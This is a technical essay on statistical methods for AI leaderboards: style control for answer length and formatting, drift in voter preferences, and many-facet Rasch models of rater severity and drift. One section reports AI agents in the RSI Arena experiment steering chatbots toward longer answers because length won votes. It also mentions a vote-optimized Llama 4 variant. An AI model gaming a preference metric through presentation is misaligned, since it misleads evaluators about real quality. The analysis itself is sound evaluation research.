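Voters have a style preference when a feature of an answer's presentation, such as its length, bullet points or cheerful tone, changes its chance of winning a vote between the same two models. For example, when two frozen models meet many times, the first may win more often in the battles where its answer is longer. This preference may be sensible, since longer answers often explain more. But if it changes over time, the gap between wordy and terse models on the leaderboard will change too.

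### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran the site. With length as the only style feature, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γz))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ, the style coefficient, measures how much that matters to voters. Arena's version has four such terms, for length and for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Arena estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together, from the same votes.

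The calculation of z starts from a relative difference:

d = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a d of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but readers will notice only the second difference. LMSYS then rescales d so that its standard deviation across battles is 1, so γ measures the effect of a difference of fairly typical size.

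Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, so d is one third. If the standard deviation of d is also one third, z is 1. LMSYS estimated a γ of 0.249 for length. If the models are equally strong, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56.2 percent, so the extra length is worth 43 rating points.

The other coefficients were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text, or 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the separate estimates for length and lists are less reliable than the estimate of their combined effect.

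The adjustment moved xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own table has the model in 6th place before and after.)

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the style controls. An AI model sorted each answer's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emoji had almost no effect. With the new controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

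Tone looks more important in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*. Arena's changelog starts two months later and doesn't record the switch. Comparing a default score from early 2025 with a later one may therefore mean comparing a raw score with one adjusted for style. The search leaderboard became an exception in August 2025, when Arena noticed that style affected votes differently there and went back to the ordinary formula.

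### Whether the preference has changed

Arena's two published sets of coefficients are nearly the same. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, a difference of 2 points for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. But the later formula also included tone, which may account for part of the effect previously attributed to length. And if the later fit used every vote to date, as the leaderboard does, the old votes would hide a change in the new ones. If a quarter of the votes were new, for example, their length coefficient would have to be about 0.205, a fall of 8 points, to lower the overall coefficient to 0.238.

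LMArena provided more direct evidence in July 2025 by plotting its style coefficients over time, which compares voters on one site using one set of definitions. It found the coefficients "fairly stable". However, the data cover only 17 April to 25 July 2025, and LMArena gives no figures beside the chart. A change too small to notice on the chart could still matter near the top of a leaderboard, since a change of 0.05 in the length coefficient makes a difference of 9 points to a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals'.

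The unit can also change, because each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, which depends on the models on the site. If models come to write answers of similar length and the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a length coefficient of 0.32 will fall to 0.24 even though voters value length as much as before. A series meant to show changes in taste should use the same standard deviation throughout.

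RSI Arena provides two recent sets of coefficients calculated using Arena's method. In this experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots blind, at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and trained the chatbot further, before a second round of voting later in October 2026. The first round's coefficients come from 795 votes and the second's from 1,096. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets.

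| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

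The length coefficient more than doubled between the rounds and the coefficient for bold text fell to about zero, but either change could be due to chance. The two length estimates differ by 0.225, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The bold text coefficient fell by about the same amount, with a similar margin of error. The fit may have divided the effect shared by the features differently in each round. Their combined effect hardly changed, since an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would have gained 118 points in the first round and 126 in the second.

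On Arena in 2024, the same answer would have gained 56 points. This difference doesn't show that people have come to care twice as much about style, because RSI Arena had different voters and questions. The length of answers also varied widely between its chatbots, with a median of 61 tokens for one and 519 for another, so a standard deviation there may be a much bigger difference than on Arena.

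A third group of voters uses compar:IA, a site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). When their formula included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 percent higher odds of winning. After they added length and several measures of language, the increase fell to 11 percent, or 18 rating points. Greater length raised the odds by 8 percent, and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 17 percent.

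These numbers can't be compared with Arena's to tell whether French voters care less about length, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference in length between the two answers. A gap of 200 tokens therefore counts the same between two long answers as between two short ones.

A style coefficient can change even when no voter's taste does. In a formula that included only formatting, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30 percent when the visitor voted after one question and by 7 percent when the visitor had asked follow-ups. If more visitors began to ask follow-ups, the overall coefficient would probably fall. The estimates for bold text also varied by subject, from 15 percent on education to 64 percent on politics, although those for the smaller subjects are imprecise.

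A change in who votes could have the same effect. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model with individual tastes to about 115,000 English-language Arena battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They found that users differ widely in their tastes for response length and tables. They estimate that for 53 percent of users, the best model is not the one that suits the average user best. But they pooled the two periods, so they did not test whether average tastes differed between them.

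Zilinskas and colleagues checked their results for changes over time by repeatedly drawing whole calendar weeks at random and refitting the formula. The interval for bold text stayed about as wide in the full formula but widened by about 30 percent in the one with formatting alone, so that estimate may have varied somewhat from week to week. This method works well for finding results that depend on a few odd weeks, but it could easily miss a slow trend. If the effect of bold text had tripled steadily since the site opened in October 2024, that trend alone would have widened either interval by only roughly a tenth.

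Existing data allow better tests. The French data include the time of each vote, so anyone could estimate a coefficient for each quarter. The log that Chen and colleagues used gives the length of both answers, so an analyst could check whether the longer answer won more or less often over time within the same pair of frozen models, and even among votes from the same identifier.

### What one coefficient does when tastes move

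The formula that LMSYS published uses one coefficient per feature for all votes, regardless of when people cast them. If the true coefficient changes, the fitted one will fall somewhere between the old and new values, and the formula will correct some models too little and others too much.

Suppose two identical models always give answers one standard deviation longer than their rivals'. One receives all its votes in an early period, when the extra length is worth 60 points (a coefficient of about 0.35). The other receives all its votes later, when the extra length is worth only 20 points (about 0.12). If both periods have the same number of votes, the pooled coefficient is about 0.23, or 40 points.

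| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| What length adds to the raw score | +60 | +20 |
| Correction with one pooled coefficient | −40 | −40 |
| **Error left in the adjusted score** | **+20** | **−20** |
| Correction with a coefficient for each period | −60 | −20 |
| **Error left in the adjusted score** | **0** | **0** |

The pooled correction leaves the identical models 40 points apart, the same gap as without style control. It subtracts the same amount from both scores, so it can't remove a difference that comes from timing. For two terse models the errors are reversed, and the early one is rated 20 points too low. A model that collected votes evenly across both periods would be rated about right.

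The remedy is to let the coefficient depend on the period t in which the vote took place:

P(A beats B in period t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ_t z))

The models' strengths stay the same across periods, and only the value of style changes. γ_t is estimated from battles in which the same models wrote answers of differing length, so each period needs enough of these battles. Arena should easily have enough. RSI Arena's 1,096 votes gave a standard error of about 0.08 for length, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 100,000 votes should reduce it to about 0.008, or 1.5 points. A small category such as expert prompts would need longer periods.

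With that many votes, a statistical test would probably detect a change in the coefficient even if it were too small to matter. A site would do better to calculate how many points the change moves each model and use that to judge whether the extra terms are worthwhile. The terms correct only for the features the site measures. If voters tire of flattery, which Arena's four features don't capture, the models that flatter will still lose points.

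### Whether style belongs in the score

The case for removing style is strongest where a developer has trained a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the leaderboard but fell when LMArena adjusted for tone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

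In RSI Arena, one agent concluded that length was "the only lever", although nobody had told the agents what the votes showed. It changed its chatbot's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another agent used a scoring model to choose prompts and saved versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, that model agreed with votes about as well as length alone did. If newer models have learned what voters reward and older frozen ones haven't, a raw score will reflect improvements in both substance and presentation.

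But a longer answer can also be a better one. LMSYS itself gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate. The formula can't distinguish votes for the reasoning from votes for the length, so style control may lower a model's score even when voters preferred its reasoning. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site, also says that stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine preference.

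In RSI Arena, the median answer of the chatbot that improved most grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its length-adjusted score rose by 172 points relative to an unchanged reference model from NVIDIA. Its answers may have become more useful, or the correction for length may be too weak for very short answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45 percent among shorter answers and by only 6 percent among longer ones, and a formula with a single length term averages over that difference. Longer answers aren't always better, since the leading chatbot kept its place after cutting its median answer from 519 tokens to 305.

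Measuring substance directly is one way to separate the two explanations. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model grade each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and included the grade in their formula. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style still had an effect, so style appears to be more than a sign of accuracy. It may still be a sign of completeness or clarity, which the grade doesn't cover.

If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that involve no voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their French rankings with seven such tests, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, so the adjustment may do no harm, but there is no sign that it helps. It can also change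 rankings drastically. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

An adjusted score also estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. In RSI Arena's second round, NVIDIA's model and the best agent-trained chatbot were nearly level after adjustment, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. When Huang, Wang and colleagues arranged 65 extra battles between them, NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18. The raw scores, which put NVIDIA's model 93 points ahead, predicted that result much better. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their real length, and may reasonably care more about the raw score.

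Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and saying what the adjustment removes. They also call for an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of identical content, to measure how much formatting alone sways people. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Those who regard style as part of quality could use period-specific coefficients too, by first removing the value that style had when people voted and then adding back the value it has today:

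current score = adjusted strength + today's coefficient × the model's average style difference

In the example, the two identical models would each get 20 points for their length, so the older one would no longer benefit from a preference that voters have since lost.

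## The many-facet Rasch model

Reweighting questions and adjusting for style can correct a leaderboard without measuring how strict its voters are. Educational testing also developed a way to measure the raters. A large examination has too many essays for one marker, so candidates who draw a lenient marker have an advantage. Boards train their markers and often have two people read each essay, but trained markers still differ. *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (Linacre, 1989), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, set out a model that estimates each rater's severity and removes its effect from the scores.

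### The formula

A facet is a source of variation that the model estimates separately. Essay marking usually has three: the answer, the criterion (such as accuracy or clarity) and the rater. When rater j marks answer n on criterion i, the model's formula is:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = q_n − d_i − s_j − t_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives rating k, and P_k−1 is the probability of the rating just below it. The left side is therefore the log-odds of the higher of two adjacent ratings. The terms on the right are:

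- q_n, the quality of the answer
- d_i, the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good marks are harder to get on it
- s_j, the severity of the rater
- t_k, the threshold between ratings k−1 and k, which is the value of q − d − s at which the two are equally likely

All four are in logits, the unit of natural log-odds. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With a single criterion and two possible ratings, the formula reduces to the earlier pass-or-fail rule.

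As with leaderboard scores, only differences matter, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. The usual choice is to set the raters' average severity, the criteria's average difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero. A rater's severity is then relative to the panel's average. If the whole panel is harsh, its raters will look normal and the answers will look poor, unless the panel also marks some answers whose quality is already known.

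### Correcting for a strict and a lenient rater

Suppose answer A has a quality of 1 and answer B a quality of 0. A strict rater (severity 1) marks A, and a lenient rater (severity −1) marks B. Ratings run from 0 to 3, with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, and each rater uses many criteria of average difficulty.

The probability of each rating is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Rating 0 has a weight of 1, and each higher rating has the weight of the one below it multiplied by e^(q − s − t_k). For B, q − s is 1, so the weights are 1, e³, e⁴ and e³, or about 1, 20.1, 54.6 and 20.1, which give the probabilities in the table.

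| | Answer A, strict rater | Answer B, lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Quality minus severity | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of rating 0 | 6% | 1% |
| Chance of rating 1 | 44% | 21% |
| Chance of rating 2 | 44% | 57% |
| Chance of rating 3 | 6% | 21% |
| **Average rating** | **1.50** | **1.98** |
| **Average from a rater of severity 0** | **1.98** | **1.50** |

The raw averages put B ahead. To correct them, the analyst needs the raters' severities, which can be estimated from a batch of answers that both raters marked. Say the lenient rater's average on that batch is 1.98 and the strict rater's is 1.02. By the formula, quality minus severity is then 1 for the lenient rater and −1 for the strict one. Both marked the same answers, so their severities must differ by 2 logits. Setting the average severity to zero gives the lenient rater a severity of −1 and the strict rater a severity of 1.

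A's average of 1.50 corresponds to a value of 0, and adding the strict rater's severity of 1 gives A a quality of 1. B's average of 1.98 corresponds to a value of 1, and adding the lenient rater's severity of −1 gives B a quality of 0, so A is ahead again. In practice, software estimates all the terms at once, but it uses the same information.

The last row of the table shows fair averages, the testing term for the ratings the answers would have received from a rater of average severity. Thomas Eckes gives a real example in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners. In a German test, 18 trained raters marked essays by 307 candidates on a scale from 2 to 5. One candidate averaged 4.33 and another 4.50, but the first had drawn the two strictest raters. Their fair averages were 4.84 and 4.12, which would have put the first candidate a level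 above the second instead of a level below. Their estimated proficiencies differ by 3.1 logits, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

Correcting for judges' severity doesn't always change the results much. In *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analysed an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another 33, but after correction the first was slightly ahead, at 0.43 logits against 0.41. The difference is far smaller than the first candidate's standard error of 0.27, so it's fair to conclude that the two were about equally good. Across all candidates, the rank correlation between raw scores and corrected measures was 0.976. Severity therefore mattered mainly to candidates who were near the pass mark or had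 an unlucky set of judges.

### What the estimates reveal about raters

The spread of severities shows how much a rating depends on which judge gives it. Among the histotechnology judges, the spread was 0.86 logits, so the odds of getting the higher of two adjacent ratings were 2.4 times as great with the most lenient judge as with the strictest. On the German test, the spread was 4.64 logits, and the odds were about 100 times as great.

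Agreement rates between raters can hide differences in severity. Two of the German raters gave the same level to 60 percent of the essays they both marked, one of the highest rates on the panel. They were also the two strictest raters, so they agreed partly because they were both harsh. One of them agreed with a lenient colleague on only 24 percent of essays, but the colleague never gave the lower mark, and the two ranked the candidates fairly similarly. Under the model, most of that disagreement comes from the difference in severity.

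Fit statistics show how consistent a rater is. For each rating, the analyst subtracts the expected rating from the actual one and divides the difference by its expected standard deviation. Outfit is the average of the squares of these values. Infit is a weighted average of the same squares that gives more weight to ratings the model expects to vary more. Both should be close to 1. Linacre suggests that values from 0.5 to 1.5 are good enough for useful measurement, though some researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3.

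In the worked example, A's ratings should have a variance of 0.49 around their average of 1.5. On answers like A, a rater who picks ratings at random would have a fit value of 2.6, and one who gives only 1s and 2s would have 0.5. The second rater shows central tendency, which means avoiding the ends of the scale.

Outfit is more sensitive than infit to a few surprising ratings. If a rater gives 19 ordinary ratings to answers like A and then gives a 1 to an excellent answer that should almost certainly get a 3, that single rating could raise the rater's outfit to 2.5 but the infit only to 1.4. A high outfit with a normal infit may point to a slip or a very unusual answer.

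A low fit value can also come from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer determines its marks on every criterion. To tell halo from central tendency, an analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and criterion. Suppose that, with most raters, it is one logit harder for an answer to score well on accuracy than on clarity. A rater who always gives both criteria the same mark will appear half a logit too lenient on accuracy and half a logit too strict on clarity. Two raters who consult each other can also produce low fit values, so these statistics are better used as a reason to review a rater's work than to diagnose the cause.

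Analysts can also give each rater a separate set of thresholds. When Linacre and colleagues did this, the spread of the judges' severities doubled to 1.72 logits and their fit values moved closer to 1. The ranking of candidates barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two models. The simpler model was good enough for scoring, but the more detailed one was more useful for training judges.

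### Why raters must overlap

The correction in the worked example depended on the answers both raters had marked. Without them, an analyst can't separate the raters' severity from the quality of the answers. In the next table, rater 1 marks only answers A and B, and rater 2 marks only C and D. Two explanations fit their ratings equally well.

| Rater and answer | Quality − severity | If the raters are equally strict | If rater 2 is stricter by 2 |
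|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, answer A | 1 | 1 − 0 | 0 − (−1) |
| Rater 1, answer B | 0 | 0 − 0 | −1 − (−1) |
| Rater 2, answer C | 0 | 0 − 0 | 1 − 1 |
| Rater 2, answer D | −1 | −1 − 0 | 0 − 1 |

A is the best answer under the first explanation, and C is the best under the second. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the explanations, because both predict the same values for them. But if rater 2 also marks A, the first explanation predicts a rating of 1 and the second predicts −1, so that rating can distinguish them.

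This overlap is called linkage, and it plays the same role as the chains of battles that connect models on a leaderboard. It doesn't require every rater to mark everything. The histotechnology board had three judges rate each candidate, each covering 5 of the 15 tasks, and varied the combinations of judges. On the German test, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects* describes another set of 8,296 pupils' scripts, each marked by two raters chosen at random from a group of 16.

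Dividing the work by task is natural but can break the linkage. If one judge marks every candidate's first task and another marks every candidate's second task, low marks on the second task could mean that it was harder or that its judge was stricter.

### OpenAI's summarisation ratings

Few researchers have applied the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings of AI systems. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied it to ratings that OpenAI collected for its research on training models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7.

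For the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. The values are low partly because raters often gave a 7. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5 percent of the time, but chance alone produces a lot of agreement when most scores are high.

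A model called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. However, the leading human-feedback model also rose to second among the AI systems when they fitted a statistical model without rater terms, so some of the change in ranking did not come from correcting for raters.

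A more serious problem is that they fitted the model to each of the 19 systems separately, because they could not estimate a version with the system as a facet. Each fit therefore has its own zero. Suppose system X is half a logit better than system Y, but X's raters have an average severity of 0.5 and Y's have −0.5. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, X's quality comes out half a logit too low and Y's half a logit too high, so Y wrongly leads by half a logit. If each fit instead sets the average quality to zero, the two systems come out equal. Neither choice corrects for differences in severity between the systems' raters.

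The separate scales would be comparable if the same raters had judged every system in the same proportions. That may be nearly true, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. But then a strict rater would have lowered every system's raw average by a similar amount, and the raw ranking would already have been roughly fair, so differences in severity are unlikely to explain such a large change. The paper also reports that raters were severe when they judged the new top system, but that system's ratings alone can't distinguish severe raters from ordinary raters judging worse summaries.

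The version with a system facet probably failed because every summary belongs to only one system. Raising a system's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit would leave every predicted rating the same. One could instead leave out the system facet, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated qualities by system. The data seem to have enough overlap for this. Until someone does it, the data are not evidence that correcting for severity changes which summariser is best.

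The paper measures central tendency by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. The measure is sound, but the paper contradicts itself in explaining it, associating central tendency with closely spaced thresholds in one place and with a large standard deviation in another. The second explanation is right. In the earlier example, thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 put 88 percent of A's ratings in the two middle categories, while thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would put 62 percent there. By this measure, one of the fifteen raters stood out for avoiding the extremes and was also among the most severe. A manager could act on this finding even if the ranking of the systems is unreliable.

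### Language models as raters

Fixing some terms in advance is another way to put separate sets of ratings on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They first fitted the Rasch model to the human ratings, then held the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the fitted values while they estimated the language models' severities from 70 heavily rated comments.

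All nine models had lower severities than the median human. Higher ratings mean more hateful comments here, so a rater with low severity is more likely to rate a comment as hateful. The estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to flag comments as hateful.

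A single severity per model was too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and item, and 30 of these 90 terms differed significantly from zero. Chance would produce only about nine, even at their loosest threshold. Every model applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than its overall severity predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Severity could also depend on the order of the items, since four models became significantly less likely to flag hate when the researchers reversed it.

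The researchers also fitted a scale to the language models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. To compare the items' difficulties, they lined up the two scales at a single item, the one about the comment's sentiment. This lets the gaps between items be compared, but an item's apparent shift between the scales depends on the assumption that the sentiment item worked the same way for people and models.

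*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people and language models find the same things hard to judge. Eight people and 17 open-weight models had rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted the many-facet model to each group's ratings separately. For each summary and criterion, they then measured how far, on average, the ratings differed from the many-facet model's predictions. They called this residual hardness.

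The two groups agreed moderately about quality (rank correlation 0.37) but barely at all about hardness (0.09). Using only the three expert raters and the larger language models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left hardness at 0.09. Language models were especially inconsistent when judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, while people varied more on coherence.

Fitting the groups separately matters less here than in the summarisation study, because adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change a correlation. When Cong and colleagues fitted both groups together, the correlation for hardness was still only 0.10. Noise is a better reason for caution, because it weakens any correlation and an average of eight people's deviations is noisy. The figure of 0.09 may therefore somewhat understate how much people and models agree about hard cases, though they probably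 agree about these much less than about quality.

### Whether the effects simply add up

The formula assumes that a rater is equally strict with every answer and on every criterion. *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from Winsteps, the company behind the standard software, states that the measures combine additively and that raters act as independent experts. The hate speech results show how the assumption of equal strictness can fail. If a rater is harsh on one kind of answer and generous with another, subtracting the rater's average severity won't properly correct the ratings of either kind.

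The usual reply is that analysts can test the assumption. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes examined raters' overall severity and their interactions with candidates, criteria and tasks. If the interactions are large, analysts can add terms for them, as Sachdeva and Boudol did. Extra terms don't always change the conclusion. When Cong and colleagues added one for each combination of rater and criterion, people and models still disagreed about which cases were hard.

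The reply works best for a small panel whose members each give many ratings. Nine raters and ten items require 90 extra terms, and each term needs enough ratings to estimate it. Followers of Rasch also tend to resist adding terms just to improve the fit. They treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the raters or the criteria, and would rather fix the test.

### Whether quality is one thing

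The model also gives each answer a single quality score, even if people rate it on several criteria. This is reasonable if answers that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that ratings of summaries on four criteria were closely related, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 (the maximum is 1). However, a halo effect would produce the same result, so this is weak evidence that the summaries differed in only one way.

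Tests of AI models that don't involve raters avoid the halo problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. A statistical model with two abilities predicted about 704,000 held-out answers better than one with a single ability. The improvement was far too large to be chance but tiny for each answer, and scores on the two kinds of questions had a correlation of 0.977 after correction for measurement error. A single scale is therefore not strictly correct for this benchmark, but using one does little harm.

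That is less reassuring for ratings of chatbots, because a correction for severity can't remove differences in taste.

A scale can also change its meaning between settings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that estimates for the same questions shift between language versions of a benchmark. To compare difficulties across languages, the study uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least. This is safer than relying on one item, as the hate speech comparison did, but it will miss a shift that affects all the anchors equally.

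### Whether the estimates can be trusted on AI data

The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a family of models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from their answers. Its standard methods assume many test-takers, whose abilities often follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks usually have thousands of questions but few models, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 conditions, using simulated data based on six benchmarks so that the true values were known. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

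Others are more optimistic. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement says that Rasch models and a common extension fit AI benchmark data well, but a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulty estimates from just 12 models hardly changed when any one model was left out, with average correlations of at least 0.97. No single model determined the results, but the correlations would be high even if all 12 models were unrepresentative, because each new estimate still used 11 of them. The simulations are better evidence because they compare the estimates with the true values.

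*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that adding questions mainly improves the estimates of models' abilities, while adding models mainly improves the estimates for questions. These results come from simulated benchmark answers instead of human ratings, so they don't transfer directly to rater models. But in both cases, the precision of an estimate depends on how much data it is based on. A rater's severity can be estimated more precisely when that rater marks more answers, and an answer's quality when it gets more ratings.

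In the German test, raters gave between 57 and 204 ratings each, and the standard errors of their severities were 0.15 to 0.30 logits. Most candidates received six ratings, and the standard errors for the examples in the Council of Europe guide were around 0.8 logits. Anyone comparing AI systems rather than single answers can average over many answers to make up for imprecise estimates of each one. But this doesn't make the severity estimate more precise for a rater who has given only a few ratings. Extrapolating from the German raters gives a standard error of about 1.3 logits for a rater with three ratings, which is more than a quarter of the distance between the strictest and most lenient raters on the panel.

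## Monitoring raters over time

The basic many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, so it works only if raters stay equally strict throughout marking. Often they don't, so testing programmes keep checking raters while they work. Most of these checks can detect one rater becoming stricter than the others, but fewer can detect a change that all the raters share, which is the kind that distorts comparisons between one year's results and the next.

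### How testing programmes check raters

*Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) lists four routine checks. In back scoring, experienced lead raters review their team's marks. In double scoring, at least two raters mark the same answer. In validity scoring, raters mark answers with known marks that have been mixed into the queue. In trend scoring, current raters re-mark answers from an earlier occasion.

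Whether a check detects a change in a rater depends on what it compares the rater with. Suppose every rater on a panel becomes half a mark stricter in the second week. Two raters who mark the same essay will still agree, so double scoring won't reveal the change. A lead rater whose standards have shifted with the team's will also approve their marks. But the change will show when the raters mark an essay that a group of experts scored before the session began, because they will all give it half a mark too little.

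| Check | Compares a rater's marks with | If one rater drifts | If all raters drift together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back scoring | A lead rater's judgment | Detects it | Misses it if the lead rater drifts too |
| Double scoring | Another rater's marks | Detects it | Misses it |
| Validity scoring | Marks fixed in advance | Detects it | Detects it |
| Trend scoring | Marks from an earlier occasion | Detects it if raters see their own earlier papers again | Detects it |

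Double scoring makes marks more accurate, but when two raters begin to disagree, it doesn't show on its own which of them has changed. In simulations, Song and colleagues found that using two ratings instead of one reduced how much differences between raters distorted estimates of candidates' ability. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters, so if both are half a mark too strict, their average will be too.

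Trend scoring can also mislead if the organisers choose the old papers carelessly. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe designs that take an equal number of papers from each score level. Some papers at the highest level got there by luck. If a fifth of the papers with the top mark of 4 really deserved a 3, raters whose standards hadn't changed would give that group an average of about 3.8 the second time, and would seem to have become stricter. Papers at the lowest level would tend to rise for the same reason, but the two effects may not cancel out. Weighting each level by its share of the original papers solves the problem.

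A programme that finds an inaccurate rater can change the marks, retrain the rater or dismiss them, according to *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*. However, *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) warns that large differences between raters can persist despite training and strict quality control.

The remaining option is to correct scores statistically after marking. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* distinguishes corrections for drift, which keep scores comparable with past ones, from rater models, which are meant to produce the most accurate score for each answer. The two aims conflict if raters have become better at spotting real faults, as Arena's voters may have.

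### One rater drifting and all raters drifting

To measure drift, an analyst can add two terms to the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = q_n − d_i − s_j − p_m − u_jm − t_k

Answer quality q, criterion difficulty d and threshold t mean the same as before. The other terms are:

- s_j, the severity of rater j in the first period
- p_m, the period term, which is how much stricter the raters have become on average by period m
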